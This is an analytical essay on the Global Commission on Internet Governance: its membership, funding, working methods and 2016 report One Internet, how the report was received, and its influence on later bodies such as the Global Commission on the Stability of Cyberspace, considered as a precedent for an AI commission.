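# The Global Commission on Internet Governance as a Precedent for an AI Commission

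## How the Commission was set up and how it worked, 2014–2016

The Global Commission on Internet Governance (the Commission) was a temporary group of 29 prominent people who issued recommendations in their own names and had no legal power. Two think tanks, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada and Chatham House in Britain, convened it in January 2014. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it. The members published their final report, *One Internet*, on 21 June 2016. Some people who want an international commission on AI have since taken the Commission as a model.

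### The dispute over who governs the internet

Internet governance means the shared principles, rules and procedures by which governments, companies and civil society shape how the internet develops and how people use it. The Commission adopted this definition, which dates from a 2005 United Nations summit. Some of the work is nearly clerical, such as making sure that no two networks use the same address and no two websites use the same name. Engineers have to agree on the protocols that let machines from different makers exchange data. The term also covers privacy law, surveillance, censorship, cybercrime and the terms on which networks carry one another's traffic.

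For much of the internet's history, the people who built it also ran it. Their way of working developed into multi-stakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society all take part in decisions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the core protocols, lets anyone contribute. Unless national law requires them to follow its standards, network operators do so voluntarily because they gain by connecting with everyone else. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names, brings together a wider and more quarrelsome set of interests, from trademark lawyers to human rights activists. Under intergovernmental governance, states decide alone. Its supporters have usually favoured the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which states vote and companies may join without a vote.

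Governments that wanted a larger role for the UN asked who had consented to engineers governing the internet. *One Internet* concedes that the technical bodies began with a small, largely Western group and could look like a closed club to newcomers, but argues that an open process makes it hard for any single interest to take over. The commissioners also feared that state control would lead to fragmentation, the splitting of the internet into national or commercial networks that no longer connect freely. In practice, internet governance did not fit either model neatly. Governments were negotiating trade agreements, mostly in secret, with rules on encryption and on where companies must store data, while ICANN had an advisory committee of more than 160 governments.

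The quarrel came to a head in 2012 at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, where ITU members met to negotiate a treaty. Some states wanted governments to have more say, including over how networks pay each other for traffic. Many others defended the multi-stakeholder model, and the vote was split. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the United States and its allies were spying online. The disclosures especially hurt the multi-stakeholder side, because the United States was its most powerful defender.

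On launch day, the Commission's conveners described the multi-stakeholder model as under threat in the Global Commission on Internet Governance's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014). They said that authoritarian states were campaigning for more control over critical internet resources and that the surveillance revelations had damaged public trust in the existing arrangements.

ICANN kept the central registers of domain names, address numbers and protocol codes under contract to the US Department of Commerce, and governments that disliked the existing system had objected to that contract for years. In March 2014, about seven weeks after the Commission's launch, the department announced that it would hand its oversight to the global multi-stakeholder community, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body took its place. *One Internet* also lists this decision among the Commission's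 triggers. The announcement shaped the Commission's work, but it came too late to have caused the Commission's creation.

The same goes for NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2014. Nearly 1,500 people from governments, business, civil society and the technical community worked out principles for internet governance there, though not unanimously.

ICANN also had its own high-level panel, with the internet pioneer Vint Cerf as vice-chair, which first met in December 2013 (ICANN, 2013). In its report, available from the Internet Society (2017), the panel supported the US decision and adopted the NETmundial principles. The Commission delayed its formal start until the panel had finished in May 2014, by which time the field already had agreed principles and one high-level report.

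### Launch, mandate and money

Bildt was still Sweden's foreign minister when the two think tanks announced the Commission at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2014. The Local's *Bildt to head global net future commission* (2014) placed the launch in the aftermath of the Snowden affair. According to CIGI (2014), the Commission was to produce "a comprehensive stand on the future of multi-stakeholder Internet governance" and a strategic vision to rally states that wanted a free and open internet. The founders had therefore already chosen between the two models, and wanted the members to help repair and defend the multi-stakeholder one.

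The Commission's mandate had four themes: making governance more legitimate, preserving innovation, protecting human rights online and avoiding systemic risk. The last theme included norms (expectations of conduct that are not legally binding) for what states may do to one another online.

The conveners also planned to present their findings at NETmundial, the ITU's main conference in autumn 2014 and the UN's ten-year review of its 2005 summit, but the final report came too late for all three. NETmundial was over before the commissioners first met, the ITU conference took place when they had barely begun work, and the UN review ended in December 2015, six months before *One Internet* appeared. Only research papers and an interim statement of April 2015 were out in time to influence any of them.

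*One Internet* lists eighteen sponsors at the back, including the governments of Canada, Jordan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, the MacArthur Foundation, the Korean internet company Kakao and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Several members of the Commission led sponsoring organisations. Dominic Barton ran the consultancy McKinsey, Angel Gurría was the OECD's secretary-general, Dae-Whan Chang chaired the Maekyung Media Group and Tobby Simon headed the Synergia Foundation. Another member, Sultan Al Qassemi, a commentator from the United Arab Emirates, was a sponsor in his own name.

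The launch plan gave governments another way to influence the Commission, through a steering committee made up of the chair, the secretariat and a few officials from interested states. None of this shows that a sponsor dictated a conclusion, and according to the imprint of *One Internet*, the views are those of the members. The Commission was free from instructions but not independent of bodies with a stake in the outcome.

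*Improving Internet Governance* (Hampson, 2018) reports that a grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre supported two meetings, travel for eight members from developing countries, research on development questions and part of the survey work. Fen Osler Hampson was one of the Commission's two co-directors. A separate project, listed in the Cybil Portal, a database of cybersecurity assistance, paid for four research papers through Chatham House.

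### Who the members were

CIGI named 25 members at Davos, and by 20 March 2014 there were 29. The preface of *One Internet* appears to list 30 members because it includes Laura DeNardis, the director of research, among the officers. The biographies at the back list her separately, under "Commission Support", which leaves 29. Based on the countries given in the preface, the members divide as follows.

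| Origin | Members |
|---|---|
| United States | 5 |
| Canada | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| Other Europe (France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden) | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific (India 2, Australia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Korea) | 6 |
| Africa (Ghana 2, South Africa, Tunisia) | 4 |
| Latin America (Brazil, Chile) | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 |
| OECD (Gurría, a former Mexican minister) | 1 |

The United States, Canada and Britain supplied 11 of the 29 members, and just over half came from Europe, the United States or Canada. Nobody came from Russia or mainland China. The mandate partly explains this, since the conveners had named the campaign for state control as one of the two threats. But the Commission therefore drafted norms for relations between states without anyone from two of the states those norms would most need to bind.

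About half of the commission's members had been ministers, legislators, diplomats or senior officials, and five had held high posts in national security. Michael Chertoff had been US secretary of homeland security, and Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, had chaired the US National Intelligence Council. Latha Reddy had been India's deputy national security adviser. Melissa Hathaway had led a review of cyberspace policy for President Obama. David Omand had directed GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency whose programmes Snowden had helped to expose.

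Several members also had technical experience. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, had done early research on hypermedia, Nii Quaynor had set up some of Africa's first internet connections, and Paul Twomey had been ICANN's chief executive. Marietje Schaake was a sitting member of the European Parliament, and Anriette Esterhuysen led the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network. No member was a serving executive of a big American platform company. The closest was Pascal Cagni, who had left Apple in 2012.

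### From the first meeting to the final text

The chronology *Global Commission on Internet Governance (GCIG)* (2015) puts the first meeting in Stockholm on 27 May 2014. IT-Online (2014) reported that the members there chose fragmentation as the subject of their next session and agreed to work through scenarios of how the internet might break up. They met in Seoul that October and Ottawa in November, then in the Netherlands in April 2015, Accra in August and Bangalore in September. Hampson counts nine meetings in all. The others were in California in February 2016, in Amman that March and in Britain, for which Hampson gives no date.

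CIGI's *Twenty-five Distinguished Experts Appointed to Global Commission on Internet Governance* (2014) introduced the first members of a research advisory network under DeNardis. They were to identify the most important issues, brief the commissioners and write papers. The network had 45 advisers by the end, according to infoDOCKET's *One Internet* (2016). They and other authors produced about 50 papers, which CIGI collected in six volumes on fragmentation, multi-stakeholder governance, trade and intellectual property, human rights, security and access. Bill Graham of the secretariat told an open session at the Internet Governance Forum (2015), a yearly UN gathering, that the papers informed the discussions but that the final report would not summarise them.

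The two opinion surveys served instead as a stand-in for the public. For the first, Ipsos (2014), a polling company, questioned 23,326 internet users in 23 countries and Hong Kong in October and November 2014. It used online panels in twenty places and other methods in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tunisia, where it had no such panels. The second survey reached 24,143 users a year later, according to the Benton Institute's *2016 CIGI-Ipsos Global Survey on Internet Security and Trust* (2016). The phrase "more than 23,000 users" in *One Internet* therefore describes each survey, not the total of about 47,500. Both surveys covered mainland China but not Russia.

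The commissioners relied heavily on one poll result, in which 57 per cent of users wanted a combined body of companies, engineers, civil society and governments to help run the internet, and 47 per cent wanted their own government to do so. *One Internet* treats this as support for the multi-stakeholder model. But the two figures add up to more than 100, so some respondents must have approved of both. The poll also excluded people who were offline, then over half the world's population.

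Schaake told the forum session that she had at first doubted such a mixed group could agree on anything definite, and that civil society groups had asked whether she should join, given some members' heavy national security backgrounds. Her test was the statement the Commission issued in The Hague in April 2015, in which members called for a "social compact", meaning a broad agreement on the rights and duties of states, companies and users online. Kathy Brown, head of the Internet Society and an official observer, recalled people all over the world working on a shared draft. According to Schaake, every commissioner supported the statement's recommendation that governments should not weaken encryption. This is the best evidence that the format could produce more than platitudes, because Chertoff and Omand had run the kind of agencies that want access to encrypted messages, and Britain, a sponsor,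 was then arguing over that very question. Schaake and Brown, however, were both insiders speaking in public to promote the work.

After The Hague, smaller groups took on single topics. Graham told the forum that someone in Gurría's position could not take on large amounts of this work, but also called Gurría an active commissioner with a strong supporting role. Anne Carblanc, an OECD official, spoke at the session about the OECD's contribution. Members disagreed about the format of the report. Schaake said some wanted three or five short recommendations, with the research in annexes. They evidently lost, because *One Internet* runs to about 120 pages with recommendations throughout. Outside participation remained limited. Divina Frau-Meigs, who had co-written one of the papers, objected that neither researchers nor commissions had reached the general public. Quaynor replied that the Commission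 had held sessions with local groups at its meetings abroad, such as the one in Ghana, but granted that these were not enough.

A secretariat drawn mainly from the two think tanks supported the drafting. Three of its members, Hampson, Gordon Smith and Patricia Lewis, were also commissioners, so the conveners had a say in the report's content as well as helping to prepare it. The commissioners discussed the draft in California and finished it in Amman, and Bildt and Gurría presented it at an OECD ministerial meeting in Cancún that June.

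Commissioners could sign the report without agreeing with every detail, as long as they endorsed it overall. According to the introduction, they didn't all agree on every detail, but "every Commissioner supports the report as a whole". This rule let a former head of GCHQ and the director of a civil society network sign the same document. It also hid disagreements within the Commission, because the text doesn't show which recommendations all 29 members wanted and which some of them merely tolerated.

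## What the 2016 report, One Internet, recommended

*One Internet* opens with three possible futures. The first is a dangerous and broken internet, where crime and clumsy regulation make the network so costly to use that people give it up. Governments put up borders online, household devices collect data for companies and spies, and attackers reach power grids and water systems. The second future brings uneven gains. More than three billion people stay offline, while trade barriers and rules on where companies must store data split the network, which could cost countries over 1 per cent of national income a year. The third is broad progress, with billions of new users online and connected devices alone adding as much as $11.1 trillion to the world economy by 2025.

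The commissioners did not assign probabilities to these futures and admitted that they had drawn them starkly for emphasis. They wanted to persuade people to act. Hall also argued for action in the University of Southampton's *The future of the Internet is at risk say global web experts* (2016), saying that not choosing was itself a choice.

Some of the alarm in the first scenario conflicts with the later chapter on crime. In the scenario, the yearly cost of cybercrime rises from perhaps $445 billion in 2016 to as much as $3 trillion by 2020. The chapter warns against relying on raw totals, because the number of users is growing too. Relative to web traffic, the attacks recorded by the security company Kaspersky fell by about 40 per cent between 2012 and 2014.

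To reach the third future, the commissioners set four aims for the internet: openness, security, trustworthiness and inclusion. An open internet carries data without discrimination and lets anyone build on its protocols. A secure one is designed with protection from the start. On a trustworthy internet, people know what companies and governments do with their data. An inclusive one reaches the people who were still offline, then more than half of humanity. The commissioners accepted that openness and security are in tension, and that taking either to its limit would do harm.

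### The social compact

The social compact was their means of getting there. They had first set it out in the statement they issued in The Hague in April 2015, which the final report reprints as an annex. It describes a bargain. Citizens give the authorities the power to keep them safe, and in return the authorities work under clear laws with safeguards against abuse. The state respects the confidentiality of companies' data, and companies promise their customers not to misuse theirs. The statement has nine core elements:

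1. Governments and others protect fundamental rights online, including privacy and personal data.
2. Police and intelligence agencies intercept communications only for purposes that the state has openly specified in advance and the law allows, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.
3. Surveillance laws are public, clear and non-discriminatory, with independent oversight and a remedy for people whose privacy the state has violated.
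4. Businesses protect the data they hold, give users some choice over its commercial use, and offer redress after a security breach.
5. The opaque market in personal data stops eroding trust in the internet. (This element names nobody who should bring that about.)
6. Communications are private between the intended parties, whatever the technology, and governments strengthen that technology.
7. Governments neither create "back doors", meaning deliberate weaknesses that give access to protected data, nor make others create them.
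8. Governments work with companies, engineers and civil society to teach the public good security habits and to train software workers.
9. States help one another to limit and deter attacks that cross borders.

Nearly all of this concerns privacy, surveillance and data security. By June 2016 the compact had grown to cover internet governance as a whole. The launch announcement that infoDOCKET reprinted lists seven principles that the compact "must include", and only two of them, the ban on back doors and users' say over their data, had been core elements in 2015. The other five cover company transparency reports, targets that are off-limits to cyber attack, insurance, algorithms and the future of multi-stakeholder governance. These differences would have made it hard for a government to tell what it would be agreeing to if it joined.

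One Internet also included no text for countries to sign. The commissioners chose "a normative rather than a prescriptive approach", which meant changing expectations first and leaving law for later. Countries would write their own versions, in whatever legal form suited them. Other countries might then copy the ones that worked, and in time these might become customary international law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as obligations. The commissioners thought that would take many years. They preferred this approach because attitudes can shift faster than diplomats can negotiate treaties, and because the technology kept changing.

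The commissioners also denied that the compact meant balancing human rights against the interests of states or companies. They wrote that the process should "by definition" produce outcomes in which everyone wins. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own remarks about trade-offs, but the plan depends on it, because nobody has to be forced to keep a compact that benefits everyone. If some parties lose, as police do when they cannot read a suspect's messages, the compact needs a way to hold them to it, and the commissioners didn't provide one.

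### The main recommendations

*One Internet* contains more than sixty labelled recommendations, along with other demands in its summary and text. It addresses governments more often than anyone else. The table lists the main recommendations. In the table, "zero-rating" means letting a network's customers use certain services without counting the data toward their limits.

| Subject | Who should act | What the commissioners asked for |
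|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Governments | Do not weaken encryption standards or make others weaken them |
| Surveillance | Police, intelligence agencies and lawmakers | Intercept communications only for legitimate purposes, within the law, where necessary and proportionate |
| Core infrastructure | UN member states | Agree not to attack it with cyber weapons |
| Insecure products | Manufacturers and sellers | Build in security and accept legal liability for quality |
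| Data breaches | Governments | Pass laws that make organisations report serious breaches publicly |
| Cyber insurance | Businesses | Buy cover for the liability costs of breaches |
| Zero-rating | Regulators | Allow no exclusive deals where competition is too weak to give users a choice |
| People still offline | Governments and regulators | Promote competition, and invest where the market falls short |
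| Internet Governance Forum | The United Nations | Fund its base budget |

One Internet firmly opposes back doors in encryption but allows for other kinds of access. It says companies should hand over data when the law requires it, if they can do so without unreasonably endangering other people's security. The commissioners noted that investigators would still have plenty of unencrypted information, such as phone locations and call records. They asked governments to start working towards international norms for emergencies in which police need protected data to investigate a terrorist attack. This left the hardest case unresolved at a time when companies and governments were fighting over it.

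The 2015 Hague statement ruled out spying to gain "political advantage". One Internet narrows this to "domestic political advantage" and adds industrial espionage to the forbidden purposes. The new wording leaves room for ordinary spying on foreign governments, which the commissioners elsewhere treated as something all states do. They were stricter about records of what people do online, arguing that a full browsing history reveals so much that agencies should need the same authorisation to see it as to read someone's messages.

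The demand for product liability is stronger in the summary than in the corresponding chapter. According to the summary, makers of information technology "must be prepared to accept legal liability" for its quality. The chapter's recommendation on connected devices is only that manufacturers take responsibility for secure design and be held accountable for fixing flaws promptly. It doesn't specify who would hold them accountable or under what law. As a milder measure, the commissioners also suggested that governments write minimum security standards into their purchasing contracts.

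Of the proposals in *One Internet*, the one linking breach reporting to insurance explains most clearly why anyone would change their behaviour. Insurers could not price cyber risk well because companies often did not disclose hacks, which left no reliable record of losses. A law requiring disclosure would supply the data, and insurers could then charge careless firms more, as they do bad drivers. The higher premiums would push companies towards better practice without a regulator having to inspect each one. The commissioners acknowledged that the insurance market was immature and lacked the capital to cover the full risk, and they asked the OECD to help with research on pricing.

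The commissioners were more divided, or at least more cautious, about zero-rating. The free access it gives to a few sites can bring health and education information to people who can't afford a full connection, and may lead some of them to buy one. It also favours the chosen sites over newcomers and treats users as consumers, with little chance to publish anything themselves. In some markets with low data limits, it can increase competition by letting small providers bypass a dominant network. The commissioners therefore asked regulators to judge the state of competition and did not call for a general ban.

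The commission also saw competition as the main way to connect the four billion people who were offline at the end of 2015, about three-quarters of whom lived in 20 countries. It wanted governments to drop special taxes on internet services and equipment, encourage firms to share networks, and lay cables alongside new roads and power lines. It also wanted public money to pay for access points in schools and libraries, and in some cases for networks that private investors would not build. It called on host governments or aid donors to connect refugees. Other recommendations cover accessible technology for disabled people, digital literacy in schools and better statistics on who is online.

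The commissioners asked the UN to pay the basic costs of the Internet Governance Forum. The UN General Assembly had renewed the forum for ten years in December 2015, but the forum still lacked stable funding. The request is small and unusually easy to check because it names a single body and a single task, which few of the commissioners' other recommendations do as plainly.

### The core infrastructure norm

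Networks around the world share the systems that direct traffic and match names to addresses, so damage in one country can spread to others. In 2008 Pakistan's government ordered traffic redirected away from YouTube to censor it, but the instruction accidentally spread beyond the local network and blocked many people outside Pakistan as well. A state that tried to disable these shared systems could presumably do much more damage.

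The commissioners thought attackers had the advantage over defenders, because attacks are cheap and only one has to succeed. Attackers can also route their attacks through computers in other countries or imitate someone else's malicious code, which makes it difficult to prove who was responsible.

The commissioners rejected an arms control treaty for cyber weapons because, they argued, nobody could verify a limit and the same code can serve attack and defence. They proposed restricting the targets instead. Because parts of the internet are a global public good, they urged UN member states to agree "not to use cyber weapons against core infrastructure of the Internet". They also wanted governments, responsible non-state groups and individuals to pledge not to target infrastructure used mainly by civilians, such as power grids and health-care systems.

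*One Internet* never defined the core infrastructure that its norm would protect. Its chapter on the subject counts the central registers of names and numbers, the routing system, the exchange points where networks meet, radio spectrum and security protocols as part of the public good, and elsewhere includes undersea cables. The report left governments to negotiate the list of protected assets and services. It also distinguished between network attack, which disrupts or damages a system, and network exploitation, which steals or views information. Under those definitions, a state that tapped a cable without disturbing the traffic would not be attacking it, so the norm would not cover much of the activity that Snowden exposed.

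No court or inspectorate would enforce the agreement. The commissioners relied instead on deterrence, which they thought could come from fear of retaliation, strong defences, and economic ties that would make a state hurt itself by hurting a trading partner. They added "deterrence by taboo", in which other states shame and shun the attacker, as they do with users of chemical weapons. They admitted that this taboo was still weak because there were no clear norms and attackers were hard to identify. An agreement among UN members would provide clear norms but would not help identify attackers.

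The report's example of successful attribution shows why attributing cyberattacks is difficult. The United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures by combining technical evidence with human sources. But a government that makes such an accusation may expose its informants, and if it blames the wrong state, it may start a conflict.

In the chapter's toughest language, the commissioners argued that states are responsible for cyber attacks launched from their territory, as they are for conventional ones, and must ask for help if they can't stop them. Other states could answer a violation with sanctions or, in extreme cases, with force. The commissioners did not set out specific penalties for violating the separate norm against attacking core infrastructure.

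### Algorithms

*One Internet* comes closest to discussing AI in its chapter on private companies, which describes firms that use statistical formulas to find patterns in large collections of data and predict what people will do. The resulting scores can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage or an insurer to charge them more for health insurance, and similar methods decide which news and search results people see. Employers had begun to use these methods in hiring, where they might reduce discrimination or introduce new forms of it. Most of the formulas were trade secrets, so outsiders could not check them.

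The commission's main example of large platforms' power to influence behaviour was an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in 2012 on about 700,000 users, many of whom did not know they were taking part. Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The first group went on to write slightly gloomier updates, and the second group wrote slightly more cheerful ones.

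*One Internet* concluded that "some oversight and accountability are needed" for decisions made by algorithms. It suggested that lawmakers could consider rules on liability, and said someone needed to work out how to divide responsibility for a bad decision among an algorithm's users, its suppliers and the suppliers of its data. Where a mistake could threaten life or deny people economic or social rights, it recommended considering carefully whether full automation was appropriate and whether to require transparency and human intervention.

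But they doubted that companies should have to publish their algorithms. They expected firms to resist, since the code was often the basis of their business and the law protected it as intellectual property, and they thought publication could also hurt the public. Google keeps parts of its search formula secret to stop other businesses from manipulating the rankings. If it revealed the whole formula, those businesses could manipulate the rankings and everyone would get worse results. Transparency might therefore harm competition as easily as help it.

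The commissioners suggested "algorithmic verifiability" as a possible compromise. A company would keep its code secret but release enough information for independent assessors to test the algorithm's effects. The commissioners noted that without some understanding of those effects, competition investigations and liability claims could become almost impossible. But they did not endorse this idea either, because it might have unintended consequences of its own. They wanted a broad study of its costs and benefits before anyone recommended regulation.

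The passage ends by recommending that governments, companies, civil society and technologists study the effects of algorithms together. This recommendation is much less detailed than the discussion before it. It names no convener, budget or deadline, and doesn't specify how transparent algorithms should be. The members understood the problem well enough to describe automated decisions, hidden bias and the case for outside testing, but they did not publish a remedy and may not have agreed on one.

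One Internet does not treat AI as a coming disruption in its own right. Its chapter on future challenges covers the sharing economy (companies such as Uber and Airbnb), connected devices and blockchain (the shared ledger technology behind bitcoin). The report lists machine learning among several technologies that might alter the balance between cyber attack and defence.

### Rival models and no new institution

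The commissioners sorted opinion on internet governance into three camps and added a fourth, which they favoured. The first camp wanted to keep the informal, voluntary system that engineers had built. The commissioners admired this system but recommended that its institutions translate more documents, meet in more regions and make newcomers feel more welcome.

The second camp wanted a larger role for international bodies, particularly those of the UN. The commissioners accepted the UN as a place to discuss internet governance, but did not want it to manage the internet. They supported the Internet Governance Forum, which has no power to make decisions. They asked the ITU's members to respect the work of the technical organisations and avoid duplicating it. They took the split vote of 2012 as proof that there was no consensus for moving internet governance into a UN agency.

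One Internet gave a single paragraph to the third camp, which wanted each state to control its own part of the internet. The commissioners predicted that if this camp succeeded, the network would break into "national fiefdoms", and they suggested that its governments cared little whether others saw them as legitimate. They did not set out these governments' own case for sovereignty or explain why it appeals to so many states.

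The commissioners preferred a more deliberate kind of multi-stakeholder governance, in which each group works out its own role. Not everyone has to join every decision, and some tasks might suit companies while others suit treaty negotiators. Their model was the plan for replacing US oversight of the internet's central registers. ICANN convened the groups that depended on the registers but had instructions not to control their proposals. The groups concerned with address numbers and protocol codes finished fairly quickly. The domain name group was much more mixed and took longer, and some governments used the process to seek the power to approve or reject ICANN's decisions. Even so, the participants produced a joint plan, and the commissioners urged the US government and Congress to accept it.

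They called this process a template for the future. It is a limited model for the social compact, which lacked three advantages those groups had: a technical service they all depended on, a fairly narrow question to answer, and a government waiting to approve or reject the result.

The commissioners did think there were too many existing arrangements, and that this was a serious problem. Governments and civil society groups had to follow their issues through a growing number of meetings around the world, which poorer countries struggled to afford. Bodies working on the same subject often did not know about one another. The commissioners asked for a "lightweight yet effective mechanism" to coordinate this work by issue, but specified that it "should not result in the creation of a new institution". Their reasons have to be inferred from the rest of the report. They thought the existing bodies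 had been remarkably successful, they had just watched governments fail to agree on a bigger role for the ITU, and a new organisation would have been one more for governments and civil society groups to follow.

*One Internet* did not say who should run the mechanism, but one of its suggestions was to coordinate through existing forums. It also recommended permanent funding for the NETmundial Solutions Map, an online tool that links governance issues with the organisations working on them. Beth Simone Noveck, a member of the Commission, was the founder and director of the Governance Lab at New York University, one of the tool's two creators.

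Near the end of the report, the commissioners conceded that they had not had time to deal fully with power politics between states, and they asked others to take up the subject. They wrote that this work would have to include the governments pursuing a "misguided vision" of internet sovereignty.

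## How the report was received and what it influenced

As soon as *One Internet* appeared, a reviewer criticized it for leaving out power politics. In The Register's *Top boffins detail how to save the open internet from breaking itself*, an analysis for readers in the technology industry, the reviewer wrote that the commissioners were "preaching to the converted" and gave no insight into why China, Russia and others wanted a different model. Without that understanding, the reviewer thought, policymakers would probably end up with the second of the three futures, the one with uneven gains.

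The reviewer also found little new in the report and matched its main recommendations to positions others already held. The United States had reached the same conclusion on back doors over the previous year, and its government already wanted companies to report breaches quickly. Regulators had been asking for security by design for some time. Ermert (2016), in *As OECD Gathers, Call For New Internet Social Compact*, counted 66 recommendations and called a number of them well known, but others interesting or surprisingly technical. The Register did praise the commissioners for drawing scattered debates into a coherent whole, and found some original thought in their criticism of the technical bodies.

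The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, was friendlier. It supported many of the recommendations and singled out those on surveillance, back doors, data protection and zero-rating. But it found others "fudged or tentative", such as those on algorithms and on police access to encrypted data. The commissioners had asked for a multi-stakeholder process to find a solution on police access.

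EFF pointed out that such processes barely existed outside the narrow field of internet names and numbers. Most users in the commissioners' poll had favoured a combined body, but none existed and the commissioners had not proposed one. This is a serious objection because the social compact depended on the same missing arrangements. EFF also doubted that the compact was realistic, since states that were putting up borders online would probably not want to join it.

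Reactions were similar that November at a panel in Geneva, which CIGI organised with Canada's diplomatic mission. According to Digital Watch's *Our Internet*, Gustav Lindström of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy praised the report's breadth, while Gonzalo Lopez-Barajas Huder of the telecoms company Telefónica thought it covered too little economics. Anne-Rachel Inné of ICANN asked how each recommendation could be put into practice.

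The charge of unoriginality is largely fair, but less damaging than it seems. The stated aim of *One Internet* was "high-level strategic advice" for policymakers, companies and engineers, and an official who has to take a position on zero-rating, breach reporting and undersea cables can use one document that gathers the best available views. Agreement can also be valuable without new ideas if the people agreeing would usually be opponents. Governments could learn more from the clause against back doors, which Chertoff and Omand supported, than from another EFF statement.

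This defence makes The Register's other complaint more damaging, though. If the commission's product was consensus, it matters who took part, and the governments that wanted state control had no one on the commission. The vagueness that EFF disliked was probably another drawback of seeking consensus, because a group that wants 29 signatures can get them by asking for further study.

### Who noticed

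Influence can mean that people notice a report, that someone with power adopts part of it, or that the commission's members and ideas reappear in later work. Attention is the easiest of these to measure, and CIGI measured it for its funder, Canada's International Development Research Centre. Hampson counted at least 1,825 media stories in 68 countries about the Commission and its research over two years. Only 104 of them, or about 6 per cent, covered the final report. By late March 2017, nine months after publication, *One Internet* had received just over 11,000 views online, nearly a quarter of them from developing countries.

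CIGI's opinion polls got more media coverage than the commission's report. The survey it released in 2016 received about 221 media citations in three and a half months, some of them for a question about shutting down the dark web, and nearly 18,000 views. CIGI may not have counted citations in quite the same way as stories, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that journalists were more interested in new poll results than in the commissioners' advice.

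The research papers drew more than 81,000 views. Nearly 38,000 of those came from Google search advertisements that CIGI paid for, with the help of a grant from Google, to promote a single paper. The papers also had more than 12,000 downloads, which are a better sign that people intended to read them. An index of think tanks awarded one paper, by the commissioners Simon and Chertoff, its prize for the best policy paper of 2015.

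These figures are respectable for a think tank, but they come from an organisation accounting for its grant, and page views don't identify the readers. Hampson thought the media coverage was inadequate and blamed the press's preference for short-lived sensations.

### The search for a policy effect

Hampson conceded in the same document that CIGI could not demonstrate a clear effect on policy. The Canadian and British governments had supported some of the Commission's meetings, but it was unclear how much of the Commission's work fed into government policy or was taken up by international organisations, civil society groups and engineers. Hampson wrote that it was hard to find a "smoking gun", meaning a policy that would not have existed without a particular piece of work. Softer signs, such as the launch at an OECD meeting and citations of the research papers in policy documents, suggest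 that officials had seen the material, but not that they changed policy because of it.

Hampson still judged the project highly successful overall. The admission deserves more weight than his judgment, because CIGI had every reason to tell its funder about any policy success.

Part of the trouble was that many issues came and went before the commissioners could have any effect. The encryption dispute in the United States and Britain, the handover of the internet's central registers and the argument over zero-rating all became prominent while they were at work. Hampson admitted that the Commission "at times chased issues rather than leading the pack". Its breadth was also a handicap, because on every subject it competed with specialists who worked on nothing else.

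Hampson drew three lessons for similar projects:

- Use topical subjects to win attention, but don't let the news of the day crowd out work with a longer life.
- Set the scope early and keep checking it, because a subject as wide as all of internet governance can scatter the effort.
- Pair policy advice with new research, so that the research has a purpose and the advice lasts longer.

The lesson about scope fits the Commission's record best. The Commission made 66 recommendations, so no government had to answer for ignoring any particular one.

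The US plan to give up oversight of the internet's central registers was older than the commissioners' first meeting. The handover can easily look like a success for the Commission, but at most the commissioners added a voice to those urging Washington to go through with it. In The Strategist's *Internet or Splinternet?* (2016), Nye described the US decision as a step towards the kind of internet that the Commission had applauded, but he did not claim that the Commission had brought it about.

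Britain, one of the Commission's sponsors, acted against the Commission's position on encryption. In November 2016, five months after the report's launch, its parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which lets ministers, with a judge's approval, require companies to be able to remove encryption that the companies themselves have applied. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets its agencies demand technical help from companies but forbids demands that would build a "systemic weakness" into a product. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

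Strong encryption spread over the same years, but the Commission can't take credit for that either. WhatsApp, for example, finished rolling out end-to-end encryption in April 2016, two months before *One Internet* came out. With their recommendation, the commissioners took one side in an argument that governments and companies were still having almost a decade later.

The Internet Governance Forum looks at first like a better case. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly gave the forum permanent status within the UN system. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), published by DENIC, the registry for German domain names, describes the reforms that followed. An expert group met in New York in April 2026 and made 68 recommendations, including longer-term planning and output more useful to policymakers. The group advised against a separate track for governments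 because it feared this might eventually turn the forum into a negotiating body.

But the commissioners had asked for funding, and the 2025 decision to make the forum's mandate permanent does not by itself settle who pays for the forum. The Commission was also not the only one to point out the problem, since EFF had complained about the forum's chronic lack of money in its 2016 review. The General Assembly made its decision in a review it had scheduled in 2015.

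### The core infrastructure norm

The best evidence of influence concerns the core infrastructure norm. In February 2017 the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, launched the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC) at the Munich Security Conference, with France and Singapore as co-founders. Five of the Commission's 29 members served on the GCSC, which ran until November 2019. Reddy co-chaired it throughout, Chertoff joined her as a co-chair in 2019, and Esterhuysen, Nye and Schaake were members. Dennis Broeders, a Dutch scholar, called the GCSC "in some regards the successor" of the Commission in the Observer Research Foundation's *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (2017).

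The GCSC had a much narrower subject, how states and others should behave in cyberspace. Unlike the Commission, it had members from Russia (Ilya Sachkov) and China (Xiaodong Lee). In 2017 it published a norm that states and non-state actors should not intentionally and substantially damage the "general availability or integrity of the public core of the Internet", or knowingly let others do so.

The GCSC then defined what the norm protects, which the commissioners had left to governments. It asked experts to rate types of infrastructure from zero (unworthy of special protection) to ten (essential), and every category scored above six. The resulting definition covers the routing and forwarding of data, the naming and numbering systems, the cryptography behind security and identity, and the cables and other transmission media.

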